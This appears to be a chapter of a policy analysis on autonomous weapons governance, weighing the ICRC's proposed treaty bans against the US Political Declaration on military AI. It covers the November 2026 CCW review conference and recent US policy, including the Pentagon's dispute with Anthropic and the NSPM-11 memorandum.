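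The ban on autonomous weapons that target people could do real harm. If enemy soldiers are dug in along a line of trees near a farmhouse, a commander may be allowed to shell the position, even though an artillery shell cannot detect that someone has put their hands up. A munition with a small warhead that struck only people carrying rifles might kill fewer civilians, yet the ICRC's treaty would forbid it and leave the artillery lawful. The declaration, by contrast, encourages states to look for ways AI could protect civilians.

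The ICRC rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. It says the proper comparison is between people who choose the targets of their weapons and people who don't, and that the second group knows less about whom it will hit. It adds that armies can put better sensors into weapons that a person directs. This is convincing when the operator has a working link to the weapon, but less so when jamming has cut the link and the realistic alternative is artillery. The ICRC supports its comparison with legal reasoning rather than measurements of civilian harm.

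The case for the ban is stronger if we look beyond a single strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that weapons of this kind would probably spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone matching a profile can hardly meet that standard. Another army could use the munition that spared the farmhouse to target protesters. A complete ban is also easier to apply than a rule that requires reviewers to judge each classifier on its merits. These are good reasons to accept the ban even though it still has drawbacks.

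The rule on keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would prohibit using automatic interceptors to protect a city from incoming missiles, even though this saves civilian lives. The 2025 paper makes no exception for this use.

### The joint appeals and the Geneva draft

In October 2023, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres together asked states to start negotiating a treaty and finish by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* contains the same mixture of bans and limits. It also describes machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is an exaggeration, because developers can stop a system from learning before an army uses it.

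By August 2026 states had still not opened negotiations. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August, a week before states met again in Geneva, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people. This time the ICRC and the UN set no date for finishing a treaty, but asked states to decide at the CCW's review conference in November to negotiate one. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that the appeal did not seek a blanket ban, and that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield.

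The expert group's draft text already contained much of what the ICRC wanted, including detailed provisions on human judgment and control and a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, a limit that had appeared in drafts from May and December 2025. The ICRC proposed adding both. Its ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase similar to wording in the landmine treaty, and any whose target profile represents a person. Neither addition included the rule about keeping away from civilians.

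The ICRC insisted that any eventual treaty would need both, but it called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations in 2027 even without them. The draft did not expressly forbid munitions from targeting people.

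## Whether the declaration has delayed a treaty or restrained the United States

The ICRC had hoped that states would agree in November 2026 to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they agreed only to more talks. Since 2023, critics of the Political Declaration had warned that it would help opponents of a treaty by giving governments something easier to support. Its defenders hoped that it would improve how armed forces, including those of the United States, use AI.

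### The charge that it displaces a treaty

A week after the declaration's launch on 16 February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The United States had opposed such negotiations for years. Stop Killer Robots contrasted the "feeble" declaration with the "international momentum" behind a treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suspected that governments opposed to new law wanted to appear to be taking action.

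The timing of the launch is weak evidence for the charge by itself, because the State Department launched the declaration at the first REAIM summit, where dozens of governments were already discussing military AI, and the Dutch hosts had set the date. Stronger evidence would show that governments did less for a treaty because they had endorsed the declaration, or that the declaration made it easier for the United States to refuse one. Officials' comments to Breaking Defense two weeks after the launch hint at the second. They described the declaration as independent of the Geneva talks, but in the same response they explained why they thought it was too early to negotiate a treaty.

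### The case for voluntary rules

The simplest argument for voluntary rules is speed. The declaration went from launch to 46 endorsers in under nine months. The landmine treaty, which campaigners regard as fast, took 14 months to negotiate and another 15 to enter into force. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States also argued for speed in a working paper for the November 2026 conference. It said states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that ratified it. Yet the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, while most states at the conference wanted a binding protocol by 2028. The American proposal was therefore hardly quick, although the protocol would have needed more time for ratification.

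Defenders also expect voluntary rules to attract states that would refuse a treaty, and the record supports them. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States all resisted binding rules at the conference. At least five of those six have endorsed the declaration. Without it, their armed forces might be under no new international commitment at all. However, the declaration has not attracted Russia, China or India, and a treaty would not cover them either.

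The declaration also covers software that lists targets, such as Lavender, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. It lets governments discuss testing and training without first agreeing on which weapons to ban.

Finally, working together has a practical benefit. In 2021, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when the declaration later came out, and the researcher Lauren Kahn argued for confidence-building measures on military AI. These are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information about testing, that can reduce accidents and misunderstandings even between rivals. Formal arms control is harder for AI because AI is general-purpose software, which inspectors cannot count as they count missiles. The endorsers attempted this kind of voluntary cooperation at their 2024 meeting in Maryland, where Pentagon staff demonstrated their toolkit.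 It is hard to tell whether the meeting changed what any army does, because the endorsers meet in private and each state decides what to publish.

### Endorsers that still want a treaty

Austria is the clearest counterexample to the charge that the declaration displaces a treaty. It endorsed the declaration and led one of its three working groups. Before the November 2026 conference, it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Belgium and Ireland have also endorsed the declaration. Support for a treaty grew during the declaration's first years, from about 90 states in early 2023 to 130 in Stop Killer Robots' latest count, though it might have grown faster without the declaration.

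France and Germany seem to fit the critics' account better. Both endorsed the declaration, and neither pressed for a fully binding text at the conference. According to Stanciuc, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. But the two governments had proposed a political declaration in Geneva in 2017, so they preferred softer texts long before the US declaration.

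The number of treaty supporters depends on who is counting and what they count:

- Stop Killer Robots' figure of 130 covers states anywhere in the world that favour a binding instrument. The campaign told Edwards that just over 70 of them had said they were ready to move to negotiations.
- The campaign's lower figure, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, dates from the midpoint of the review conference. It appears to cover support at that meeting. The CCW has only 128 members, and some supporters of a treaty are not among them.
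- Figures above 160 come from votes in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, but it set up consultations and did not open treaty negotiations. The United States voted for it.

The General Assembly votes are therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. They do show that the American position changed, because the United States voted against the next such resolution in 2025.

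### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work in early September. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the expert group's final report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. It called the November conference "a decisive moment".

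The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The account is partisan, but news reports support its main points.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed its five-year process. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year, as the ICRC had asked.

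By Thursday evening, the main parts of the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Negotiate" now had the alternative "consider and formulate", and "protocol" had the alternative "instrument or instruments". Another sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Løvold attributes this weakening to Russia and the United States.

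On Friday, delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. During the night, the states that wanted a treaty gave up the framework protocol, then any protocol, and then the presumption that the instrument would become a protocol. At about two in the morning, delegates were discussing whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three delegates had removed both.

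Delegates announced the result an hour later. Over the next two years, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. It could become a protocol, but any CCW member, including Russia and the United States, could block that.

The decision is still a small advance on the expert group's previous mandate, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared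 leaving with nothing.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armed forces were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Another campaigner, quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), called the deal a "nothing burger".

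The American proposal fits the critics' view that Washington offers voluntary rules to avoid binding ones, but it does not show that the declaration caused the outcome. Russia never endorsed the declaration, had opposed a treaty before the declaration existed, and objected to the crucial words at the end. Russia's objection alone was enough to block a negotiating mandate under the consensus rule. The United States also had reasons for opposing a mandate that did not depend on the declaration. It argued in the working paper that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

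The United States asked the conference for a new non-binding text on autonomous weapons, which its declaration barely covers. It did not tell the conference that the declaration made further rules unnecessary.

Negotiations outside the CCW would be a better test of whether the declaration is displacing a treaty. Løvold argues that states serious about the problem must now negotiate there, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty, so each endorser of the declaration would have to decide whether to join. If several declined, saying they already followed the American principles, critics would have evidence of displacement, which they now lack.

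### American policy since the start of 2025

The Biden administration produced the declaration. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has concentrated on adopting military AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, encouraged the armed forces to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". In the strategy, Hegseth also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

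Human Rights Watch cautiously suggested that the strategy had dropped the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. It was right to hedge, because the requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which the strategy did not cancel. The department still relied on the directive in a statement quoted by NOTUS, maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

That statement makes the directive sound stricter than it is. According to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this by deciding carefully when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, even if no operator approves each strike.

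A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the same issue in February 2026. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models, but the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. The Political Declaration could not have settled the dispute because it does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. For a time, Anthropic's terms of use were stricter on these weapons than any commitment the US government had made to other states.

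The same month, the United States declined to endorse the outcome document of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain. China also declined, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. The non-binding text covered much the same subjects as the American declaration, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States had supported the outcome documents of the two earlier summits. Its refusal counts against the hope that voluntary texts can keep a major power involved when a treaty cannot, though it does not mean that the United States had stopped testing weapons or training soldiers.

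President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention the Political Declaration, but it contains many similar requirements. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, test it rigorously and train staff in its limitations, while commanders remain accountable for keeping its use within the law on civil liberties. The memorandum also criticises America's competitors for using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

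Other parts of the memorandum loosen or remove limits. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says, in introducing Nguyen and Horowitz, that observers largely considered this a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The pledge the drafters cut from the declaration in 2023 was on the same subject. The new memorandum's public text doesn't include the Biden-era bar, although other policies may preserve it.

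The most important instruction for autonomous weapons is to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted the update could radically change the American approach. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for a narrower revision. The deadline passed on 3 September. There was no clear public sign of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version, which requires human judgment, is probably still in force.

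Some senators want to make that requirement harder to remove. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The State Department deleted the first of these phrases from the declaration in 2023. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by rewriting its own directive.

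The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). None of this breaches the declaration, which sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons a state may build or how widely it may use them.

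The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but it has not clearly reaffirmed it either. The endorsers planned to meet again in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did. The declaration does not expire or need renewal, so the United States can remain an endorser without doing anything.

American compliance with the declaration would be weak evidence that it has restrained the United States, because the drafters took most of the measures from existing Pentagon policies. Better evidence would be a weapon or use of AI that the United States gave up or changed because of the declaration, but there is no well-documented public example.
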